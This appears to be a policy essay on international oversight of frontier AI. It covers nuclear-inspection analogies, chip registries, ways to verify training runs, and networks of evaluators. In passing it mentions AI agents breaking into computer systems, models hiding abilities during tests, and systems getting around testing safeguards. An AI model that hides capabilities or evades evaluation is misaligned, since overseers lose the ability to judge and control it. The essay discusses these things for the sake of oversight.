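Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real computer systems. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
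2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers an agreed duty. Governments might agree to meet, for example, once a model can break into a bank's network without human help.

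Twenty-two people signed at launch: two Finnish leaders, one leader or foreign minister from each of nineteen other countries, and the president of the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European. The others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Austria joined almost at once, and the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had still not signed, according to krone.at's *KI-Regulierung*. By 2 November about 30 countries had signed, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

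President Macron launched a separate Paris Call on 9 November, which makes France easy to miscount. France signed it with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, which had all signed the September text, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the newspaper does not list the United States as a signatory. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways of interrupting their models, but *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) points out that the French communiqué gives no timetable or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

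The September Call leaves almost everything about the proposed institution open. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the call isn't binding, doesn't create a UN agency and doesn't set the thresholds. "Enable verification" could mean publishing test methods or sending inspectors into data centres. The signatories also don't specify what governments would do once they had met. Støre's comparison of the institution to the IAEA, reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026), suggests that he has inspectors in mind.

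Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European law and the laws against computer attacks, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. He is right that they needn't wait for a treaty. But prosecutors usually act after a break-in, and China's government wouldn't learn from a trial in California what other American developers were training in secret. If each government will limit its own developers only when it knows the other is doing the same, someone has to check what developers in both countries are doing.

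### How nuclear inspectors work

The IAEA opened in 1957, but most of its inspections depend on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five countries as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise to negotiate disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the agency check. In return they get help with peaceful nuclear technology. The checks have four stages:

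1. *Declaration.* A government tells the agency what nuclear material it has and supplies the designs of the plants that handle it.
2. *Accounting.* Plant operators measure what enters and leaves, and inspectors look for a gap between the records and the stock.
3. *Inspection.* Inspectors visit the plants, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras behind. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, which may reveal work that the government hasn't declared.
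4. *Referral.* If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board of 35 governments can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The accounting uses simple arithmetic:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 15 kg and ends with 104 kg. One kilogram is unaccounted for. That is well below the 8 kg the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb, and it could be a measurement error, but an inspector would want an explanation.

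Accounting can't find material that a government never declared. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the agency regularly inspected its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places in countries that accept it. Referral is also unreliable, because the five recognised nuclear powers are the permanent members of the Security Council and each can veto sanctions. The Council did impose sanctions on Iran after a referral in 2006. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb three years later.

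### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The first American proposal for an atomic agency went much further. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission, proposed an authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the system was working.

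The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban on nuclear weapons and the destruction of existing ones before any controls. It refused to give up its veto and expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority. Inspectors would have seen the industry of a very closed country, while the Americans kept their bombs and their knowledge of how to make them. The commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. Stalin had already started a bomb project by 1946, so he might have rejected a more generous plan too. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

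### What carries over to chips

Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear material. Belfield (2024) compares the two supply chains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers agree to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chips are also easier to count, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, whereas some plutonium always sticks to the pipes in processing plants.

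But it is much harder to tell what someone has done with a chip. An inspector who finds weapons-grade uranium in an ordinary power station knows that something is wrong. A chip that trained a dangerous model looks the same as one used for harmless work such as sorting photos, and computation leaves no physical residue to test.

Model weights are also harder to track than plutonium, because a thief can copy them without leaving a gap in the stock, and those of the 400-billion-parameter example model would fit on a portable hard drive. An agency could therefore limit the training of new models but could hardly recover existing ones. Eight kilograms of plutonium will make much the same bomb in twenty years, but the compute a developer needs for a given level of ability keeps falling as methods improve, so the agency would also have to keep revising its limits.

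### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, combines four institutions, each of which could start before the next is complete:

1. *Domestic regulation.* Developers notify their government before a frontier training run, assess the risks, protect the weights and share test results. Regulators could later gain the power to stop a run or a release.
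2. *An International AI Agency.* It promotes research and shares the benefits of AI, while also developing safeguards and monitoring whether countries' regulation meets them. It could grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, and would eventually try out audits and inspections of data centres.
3. *A Secure Chips Agreement.* Only countries that comply with the agency's safeguards may import the most advanced chips. This starts with a unique identity for every chip and a register, followed by records of each change of owner and random audits.
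4. *An allied public-private project.* The United States, its allies and companies carry out frontier training together in highly secure facilities. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the project's last phase.

The plan depends on controlling access to chips. A developer that refuses oversight can't assemble enough chips for a frontier run, and a country that refuses it can't import them. This gives most governments a much stronger reason to accept inspections than an appeal to the common good would. It puts less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and the pressure on China would weaken as Chinese production grew. The November 2026 export rule already makes some access to chips conditional on American policy rather than on an international agency's findings.

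The fourth institution would also concentrate a lot of power. Belfield thinks a joint project could be safer and more legitimate than one led by a technology giant or a single state, and involving several governments would probably help. But whoever directed the project would control the chips, the weights and the alignment methods, and few rivals would be left to expose its mistakes. Some people would rather spread oversight across many bodies, as with the internet.

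Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger training runs, which only five to ten companies could afford. He acknowledges that his proposals would be much less attractive if developers found far more efficient methods or could train across scattered data centres. He also expects the full system to take years or decades. Some of the conditions he started from no longer hold. President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025, and his administration rejects central control of AI.

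### A draft agreement to limit training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, propose stopping frontier training altogether in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They write that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and they consider even that risk unacceptable. They want to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, possibly for decades, while people keep using today's AI.

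Their draft sets these limits, which governments could later change:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The example model used 36 times the upper limit, and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, used about four times the limit. The coalition would find existing chips, gather them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory.

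Better algorithms could still make small training runs more dangerous, so the draft also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. Inspectors would enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This restriction is the most troubling part of the proposal, because a government would need to watch scientists closely and could use the same powers against researchers it disliked. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarianism but think the present race creates more.

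The two designs differ most in who is in charge:

| | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | The United States and its allies first, then countries that accept the safeguards | The United States and China first, then as many countries as possible |
| What they gain | Advanced chips, research and a share of the benefits | Assurance that nobody is secretly building superintelligence, plus security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses |
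| Who inspects | National regulators, with the international agency monitoring them | The coalition's inspectors, while the United States and China also gather their own evidence |
| What follows a breach | A developer must stop training and may face sanctions, and a country loses chip imports | Sanctions, visa bans and export controls, then disruption of the project if needed |

Scher and colleagues' proposal treats countries more equally than the NPT in one respect, since its limits apply to the United States and China too. But at first, only those two countries would sit on the council that governs the agreement. Kenya would have to accept limits it had no vote on, perhaps under threat of sanctions. Scher and colleagues defend the small council as quicker and more realistic, and they expect other powerful states to join it. Their proposal also avoids one of the problems with Baruch's plan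 by having the United States give up its lead from the start, although this makes American agreement less likely.

If China or the United States broke the agreement, the other would have no higher authority to turn to. It could leave the agreement, impose sanctions or try to disrupt the project, but disrupting it could start a war with a nuclear-armed state.

### Counting the chips

A low limit on training is hard to enforce because a secret project needs so few chips. At the speed assumed earlier, a developer could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months with:

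Chips needed = 10²⁴ / ((4 × 10¹⁴) × (1.56 × 10⁷ seconds))
≈ 160

At the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, 160 H100s would cost about $5 million, and they would draw around 0.3 megawatts, far too little for a grid operator to notice. A secret run as large as the example would be much easier to spot. The low limit therefore gives a wider margin of safety, but inspectors have to track almost every chip to enforce it.

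The 16-chip rule helps enforce only the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach that limit, but only 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the point at which a developer needs approval. The same chips could also run the example model, so people outside the monitored facilities could keep using quite capable AI, including for research that the agreement prohibits.

Governments could start counting new chips now by having manufacturers report serial numbers to a register. This would take legal authority and the companies' cooperation, but no new technology.

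Older chips are a bigger problem, because many have changed hands several times and smugglers have moved some. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. These methods should find most large clusters, but probably not every group of 160 chips, and the US government approved more than 800,000 chips for sale to Chinese buyers alone.

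### Inspecting a data centre

Inspectors could visit a declared data centre today if its owner and government let them in. They would compare the serial numbers with the register, check for tampering and seal some of the equipment, but they wouldn't have to test every chip.

Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips, but its owner has moved 1,000 elsewhere and left dummies in the racks. An inspector who tests 300 chips at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. If the owner has moved only the 160 chips needed for the secret run, the inspector has to test about 1,900, which is tedious but feasible. Sampling can't detect chips that were never in a declared data centre.

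No international body has the right to inspect AI data centres. A few governments could still run trial inspections at the data centres of willing operators, which would show how long an inspection takes and what secrets it exposes.

### Checking what a training run did

An inspector who has found every chip still has to learn what the chips are doing. The inspector can't determine this from usage reports and electricity bills, as the earlier training example showed.

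Belfield describes a more private method, which the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. An auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips that are supposed to be idle. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the method can't detect when a chip that is allowed to be in use is running the wrong job.

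To check the training run itself, an inspector could have the chips save copies of the weights at intervals. The developer would then supply its data and code, and the inspector would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training to see whether each leads from one saved copy to the next. Repeating 1% of the example run would occupy 1,000 chips for about ten days. The numbers wouldn't match exactly, because chips can round the same calculation slightly differently, so the inspector would need to decide how much difference to tolerate. No developer appears to have put a frontier run through a check like this.

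It would also reveal a lot to the inspector. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. American developers would presumably object too. One answer is to repeat the calculation on a sealed computer that both governments have examined and that reports only whether the developer passed. But each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the machine.

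Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. They hope that tamper-resistant features on the chips will eventually distinguish training from ordinary use, so that fewer inspections are needed. That distinction is becoming less clear because, in some newer training methods, a model spends much of its time generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

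Small training jobs are even harder to verify. The earlier distillation example falls below even the lower limit, unless the rules also count the compute used to train the original model.

Verifying a capability threshold, as the September Call suggests, requires testing the model itself. Government institutes can already test open-weight models without anyone's permission, and other models if the developer gives them access. But a developer could keep its most capable model secret, and a model might hide an ability during a test. The Call mentions AI systems that got around testing safeguards.

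More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. They want governments to have the option of slowing AI development, and their request implies that the tools to do so aren't ready.

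### Whether a crisis has to come first

Wilkinson and colleagues think the main obstacle is political. The United States has no incentive to restrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China won't open its models to outsiders. They therefore expect rapid progress only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse or the loss of control over an AI system, makes inaction unacceptable. They want governments to prepare for one by drafting treaties, agreeing on red lines and giving AI safety institutes emergency powers.

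One of their examples is the Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in April 1986. By September, governments had adopted two conventions, on early notification of nuclear accidents and on assistance after them. The IAEA was almost thirty years old, which supports the argument that governments make the best use of a crisis when institutions are already in place. But the conventions didn't give inspectors new powers, and governments agree to report accidents far more readily than they agree to let foreigners into a secret facility.

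The Baruch Plan is a stronger counterexample. Baruch presented it less than a year after the atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and everyone at the UN knew what the weapons could do. The bombings put international control on the agenda, but they also gave the Soviet Union an urgent reason to build its own bomb. An AI disaster could likewise persuade a government that it needs better AI than its rivals.

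The AI incidents of summer 2026 had a similar but smaller effect. Within about three months of the attack on Hugging Face, governments had produced the September Call, the White House Accord and the US–China incident channel, none of which lets international inspectors enter a data centre. Wilkinson and colleagues, who wrote before the attack, could reply that it did too little damage to change anyone's interests. That may be true, but the theory is hard to test if every crisis that doesn't lead to a treaty counts as too small.

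Their advice to prepare is sound even if a crisis turns out not to be enough. Diplomats with a good draft can finish a treaty in five months, but engineers may need years to develop a reliable way to check a training run.

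## Proposals to spread oversight across institutions and regions

Some proposals would divide oversight among several bodies instead of giving it to one international agency. One body could write standards for testing models while several others carry out the tests. Another could collect incident reports, and a panel of scientists could advise governments on the results. This division would make it harder for any one government or company to control every decision or suppress a finding it disliked.

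Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, proposes a multi-stakeholder version in which governments set the rules, companies provide access and technical information, researchers test the models, and civil society groups point out harms that the others overlook. He wants to make sure that nobody controls all the knowledge needed to govern AI, but he doesn't think everyone needs an equal say.

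Oversight can be divided among institutions and still include a central agency. The column in The Indian Express that compared AI with cyber security recommends several layers of oversight. National laws would bind developers, agreed capability thresholds would trigger tests before release, companies would report incidents across borders, and a scientific body would establish the facts. Only the most capable systems would also need verification like that of the nuclear agency. The other layers could take effect while engineers were still developing ways to check a training run.

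### Polycentric governance

Governance is polycentric when several decision-making centres are formally independent but take account of one another. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the idea in 1961 to defend American cities' overlapping local governments, which many reformers thought wasteful and wanted to merge.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom tested the reformers' view by studying police forces. In Indianapolis in the early 1970s, she and her colleagues compared three communities that had their own small forces with similar neighbourhoods served by the large city force. The small forces generally gave residents better service. However, the best size for an organisation depended on the job. Her later research in other cities found that small forces did well at patrolling, while larger organisations had an advantage in services such as crime laboratories.

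Ostrom went on to study how communities share fisheries, forests and irrigation water, and won a Nobel prize in economics for this work in 2009. The arrangements that lasted usually had rules suited to local conditions, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences. Where the resource was large, small groups worked within larger ones.

Elinor Ostrom's police research suggests a sensible way to divide AI testing between specialist centres and local testers. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes rare expertise and secure facilities, as crime laboratory work does. Testing whether it gives safe advice to a Kenyan nurse takes people who know Kenyan clinics. Her work on shared resources is less encouraging for AI oversight. A farmer can see that a neighbour is taking too much water, and the village can cut off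 the neighbour's supply. People in Nairobi can't see a training run in Texas, and they have little to withhold from the company that runs it.

### What the existing bodies may do

Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation tells Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that the United Nations has discussed AI since 2013, when an investigator for its Human Rights Council raised the problem of autonomous weapons. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for governments and other participants, and the Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026.

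No more than two of the panel's 40 members may have the same nationality, so the panel must draw on at least 20 countries. The United States and China can hold at most four seats between them. When the General Assembly approved the members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

The panel's job is to summarise existing research each year without telling governments what to do. It has no right to test models or see developers' records, so it depends on what companies and researchers publish. The Indian Express column groups the panel with summit declarations and other international principles that supply "vocabulary without obligation". That description is accurate, but some vocabulary would be useful, because the United States and China have set up a channel for AI incidents without defining an incident. A panel with members from both countries could at least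 suggest a definition.

Governments disagree about what the UN should do. [Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, a UN Foundation newsletter, lists the proposals leaders brought to the General Assembly in September 2026. Türkiye wanted a UN convention, Singapore a looser framework convention, and Britain a set of global principles. Germany and Singapore wanted mandatory testing and incident reports. Dwan adds that richer and poorer countries see the risks differently, which makes it harder to agree on what to test for.

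Government AI institutes do more of the practical work. Their international network began in November 2024 with ten members:

| Region | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
| Europe | Britain, the EU, France |
| North America | Canada, the United States |
| Africa | Kenya |
| Latin America | None |

China was not among them. The institutes differ greatly in funding. Britain's grew out of a task force that started with £100 million in 2023, while Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years. Both sums are a small fraction of what the leading developers have raised.

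AI safety institutes have tested models together, including in a 2025 exercise that checked, in several languages, whether AI agents leak private data or help with fraud. They usually need a developer's agreement to test a closed model, and few besides the EU's AI Office have legal power over developers. A panel of up to 60 independent experts can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

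Other regional bodies mostly write guidance. The African Union, with 55 member states, adopted an AI strategy in 2024, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a voluntary guide the same year. Neither organisation can make a frontier developer hand over a model for testing.

The biggest gap is in collecting incident reports. No international body receives them from every developer, and even the EU's legal duty to report leaves a lot out. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. It also has not said whether it told the AI Office about the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this. Görgen's *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026) describes Gold Eagle, a clearing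 house for software flaws that the United States has created and the Treasury runs with other agencies. It uses frontier models to protect American infrastructure. A hospital in Peru may have the same flaws but is not represented in Gold Eagle.

### How the internet's organisations divide their work

Komaitis takes his model from the internet, which works worldwide without a central authority. Suppose someone in Nairobi opens the website of a Brazilian newspaper. Several organisations have made this possible:

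1. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) developed the technical standards that let the Kenyan and Brazilian networks exchange data.
2. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the top level of the naming system, which directs addresses ending in ".br" to the Brazilian registry. It also distributes large blocks of numerical addresses to five regional registries.
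3. The African registry, AFRINIC, assigns some of those numbers to Kenyan networks, and its Latin American counterpart does the same for Brazil.

Internet security developed in a similar way. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between computers, disrupted much of the internet, and responders were poorly coordinated. Afterwards an American team set up a centre to handle such emergencies. Governments, companies and universities created their own teams, and the centre didn't become a world authority. Since 1990 many of these teams have exchanged information through the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST).

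Komaitis wants AI institutes in different regions to evaluate models and compare their results. For example, an evaluator in Nairobi may notice a language problem that one in Silicon Valley misses, and an evaluator in London should be able to compare that finding with its own. He thinks this requires common standards, safe ways to share sensitive information, accreditation for competent institutes, and controlled access to models. Komaitis supports the September Call for Control's proposal for independent evaluation more firmly than its idea of a new global institution.

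The internet's history gives him some good evidence. AFRINIC had no functioning board from 2022 to 2025 while it fought several lawsuits, yet African websites stayed online and the other four registries kept operating. But the internet was under more central control than the comparison implies, because until 2016 ICANN ran the top level of the naming and numbering systems under a contract with the US government.

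Incentives are a bigger difference. A network's owner has a strong reason to follow the IETF's standards, because the network can't exchange data with others otherwise, but a developer that ignores a safety standard can still sell its model. Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. This matters most for access to models, because a few companies can refuse access even if more institutes share expertise.

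[Re]Group Playbook suggests that aviation may be a better guide. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets minimum standards, but national authorities certify aircraft and license airlines. If a country's authority does its job badly, other governments can refuse to let that country's airlines land, so the international agency doesn't have to enforce the standards itself. Governments could similarly refuse to buy a model, or to let cloud companies in their country host it, unless an accredited evaluator had approved it. This would work less well for open-weight models.

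### Martin and Kelly on restraint and audits

In a two-part article for *Just Security*, an online law and policy journal, the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly begin with the rivalry between the United States and China rather than, like Komaitis, with a shortage of independent expertise. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published the following day, argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit.

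Whether restraint is rational depends on what each government values most. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a government values joint restraint at 3 points and an uncontrolled race at 1. If it holds back while its rival races, it gets 0. If it races while its rival holds back, it gets 2, because it wins but has to live with a dangerous technology. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back:

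Value of restraint = 3*p*
Value of racing = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1

Restraint is better if *p* is above one half, so audits could make the difference by giving each government good reason to think the other is complying. But if a government values winning alone at 4 points, racing is worth 3*p* + 1, which is always more than the 3*p* from restraint. Audits could then help only by exposing a breach early enough for the other side to respond, so that the cheating government would get 4 points only briefly before falling back to 1.

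American officials who want to lead first and negotiate later seem closer to the second case, at least while they think they can win safely. Martin and Kelly's conclusion is more convincing for systems that either government fears it couldn't control, since winning a race to build such a system would be worth much less.

The two approaches could work together. Komaitis's network could train and accredit the auditors that a bilateral agreement needs, and the agreement could give those auditors access that the network can't obtain alone. China would have to accept the auditors and have some part in choosing them, which is difficult while it remains outside the network of institutes.

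### Five evaluators and one release

An invented example shows how much a network's results depend on its rules. Suppose five independent institutes test a model before release. If the model has a serious fault, each institute has a 0.4 probability of catching it. If the model is sound, each has a 0.05 probability of raising a false alarm. If any one institute can halt the release:

Probability of catching a fault = 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92
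Probability of halting a sound release = 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

Requiring more institutes to agree reduces both numbers:

| Who can halt a release | Faulty models caught | Sound models halted |
|---|---|---|
| A single institute, with no others | 40% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 92% | 23% |
| Any two of five | 66% | 2% |
| Any three of five | 32% | 0.1% |

If developers submit 100 models a year and ten have serious faults, the any-one rule catches about nine but also halts 20 sound models. The two-institute rule catches between six and seven and halts two sound models. The three-institute rule catches about three, which is worse than relying on a single institute. Majority voting therefore performs badly when faults are hard to find.

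The any-one rule also gives every institute a veto, which its government could use to delay a foreign rival's model. One remedy is to let any institute halt a release for two weeks, but require a second institute to confirm the fault for the halt to continue. The other institutes would know where to look, so they would be more likely to find a real fault than they were the first time.

These figures hold only if the institutes make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the developer's data and miss the same faults, together they catch no more than one would, and the 92% falls to 40%.

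Suppose, in a less extreme and more realistic case, that 40% of serious faults leave no trace in the data the developer supplies. Each institute catches two thirds of the rest, so it still catches 40% overall. Under the any-one rule, five institutes now catch just under 60% of the faults, and a sixth adds almost nothing. But if one of the five gets its own access to the model and can catch 40% of every kind of fault, the total rises to about 76%. An evaluator embedded in the company might provide such access.

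### Duplication

Companies complain about having to satisfy several regulators. The International Chamber of Commerce warns that differences between national AI standards already make business more expensive, according to [Re]Group Playbook. Five institutes may each ask for the same documents in a different format, and small countries may spend scarce money repeating a test Britain has already run.

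Some of this repetition is useful. In the example, four extra institutes raise the share of faults caught from 40% to 92% if they look in different places. Most of the money is wasted if all five run the same published test on the same version of a model.

Komaitis wants evaluations in London and Nairobi to be comparable, but the easiest way to achieve that is for both to use the same test, and the institutes would then tend to miss the same faults. They would do better to share a reporting format and a short set of common tests, and to spend the rest of their time on tests of their own choosing. Keeping some of those tests secret would also make it harder for developers to train models to pass them.

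Politics can create common blind spots too. The Trump administration has narrowed the institutes' work to cyber security and alignment, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. Both are important, but if every institute adopted the same focus, the network would be much less likely to notice that a model discriminated against job applicants or gave bad medical advice in Hausa.

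### Choosing the weakest evaluator

Developers could easily shop around for a lenient evaluator if governments agreed to recognise one another's certificates. Suppose a model needs approval from only one of the five institutes, and the developer may keep trying until it gets it. A faulty model is now stopped only if all five institutes catch the fault:

0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01

The same five institutes catch 92% of faults if any one of them can halt a release, but only 1% if any one of them can approve it. Under the first rule, adding a weak institute does no harm unless it raises many false alarms. Under the second, it gives the developer another chance to get a faulty model through.

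Accreditation would help by excluding the worst evaluators, but someone would have to judge them. [Re]Group Playbook notes that companies that want to audit AI models still lack a globally recognised benchmark. The network could plant known faults in a test model and measure how many each institute finds. An institute that found only 10% of them would lose its accreditation, or at least its power to approve a model alone. Drawing the institute by lot would also stop the developer from choosing its own evaluator, although it would catch fewer faults than using all five institutes.

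### Power to stop a release

An institute that finds a fault usually can't stop the release. Suppose five institutes together catch 92% of faults, but developers act on only half of their warnings. The network then prevents 46% of faulty releases, barely more than a single institute would prevent if its decisions were binding. Even perfect tests would raise that figure only to 50%.

Publishing the results puts some pressure on a developer, especially if its customers are banks or hospitals with a lot to lose. A network can also pass its findings to a body with legal power, such as the AI Office or a central bank. That body could keep its power rather than hand it to the network. A developer would also find it harder to dismiss a fault that five institutes had described in the same terms.

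A network of institutes would still leave the most important decisions with whoever controls the company, the market or the chips. It makes a dangerous model harder to hide from those people, but it can't make them act.

### Seats without influence

Kenya is a founding member of the network of institutes, but membership doesn't entitle it to test OpenAI's next model before release. Suppose Kenya's institute is one of the five in the example and can publish its findings but can't halt a release. If it can't test the model, the other four still catch 87% of ordinary faults, so its absence seems to make little difference for those faults. But if the other four don't test in Swahili, the proportion of Swahili-only faults caught falls from 40% to zero.

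Averages understate the harm of leaving out a region, because they count all faults equally and the people who suffer from a particular fault may all live in one place. A practical remedy is to let each institute halt a model's release in its own region or in the languages it tests. A false alarm in Nairobi then wouldn't delay the release in Tokyo. Developers could respond by releasing in small markets last or not at all, so a shared institute for East Africa or the whole continent would have a better chance of avoiding this than Kenya's alone.

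Görgen's broader objection is that the leading developers are designing the institutions that will regulate them. He says Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards and make access to the technology conditional on following them. Görgen fears that poorer countries will supply data, energy, minerals and customers while the forum's members collect most of the gains. Seats on a UN panel wouldn't prevent this if the important decisions were made elsewhere.

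The Indian Express column advises India to join any open framework but to make its support for oversight conditional on fair access to compute and models. Smaller countries would have to make that demand together. They should ask for terms that outsiders can check, such as a set number of days to test each new model before release and enough paid staff to do the testing.

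## Public input into how models are trained to behave

An outside institute can test whether a model follows its developer's rules, but the developer still chooses the rules. Since 2023, a few companies and research groups have tried asking members of the public to help choose them.

### The 2023 experiment

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, ran the first large trial, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

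The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that this kind of training couldn't meet, such as having the AI report crimes, which left 275 statements.

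Polis then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement:

Group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81. A statement with 100% support in one group and 60% in the other scores only 0.60, although most people in both groups support it. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so the statement scoring 0.60 would have been excluded.

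*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic alignment but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The consensus score is stricter than a majority vote, but it protects only minorities large enough for the software to detect. If 50 people in a group of 400 opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score about 0.88.

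To use the statements in training, the researchers merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions to an AI judge. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in whether they used the public's constitution or Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities.

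The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model seems to have declined political questions more often, and its answers matched the opinions of Americans of every political leaning slightly less well. This is consistent with the participants' request for an impartial chatbot, not one that shared their politics.

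Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow particular principles. The model trained on the public's principles was only for research, but Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, released in 2024.

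### OpenAI's consultation on the Model Spec

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Two years later it consulted the public on its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English.

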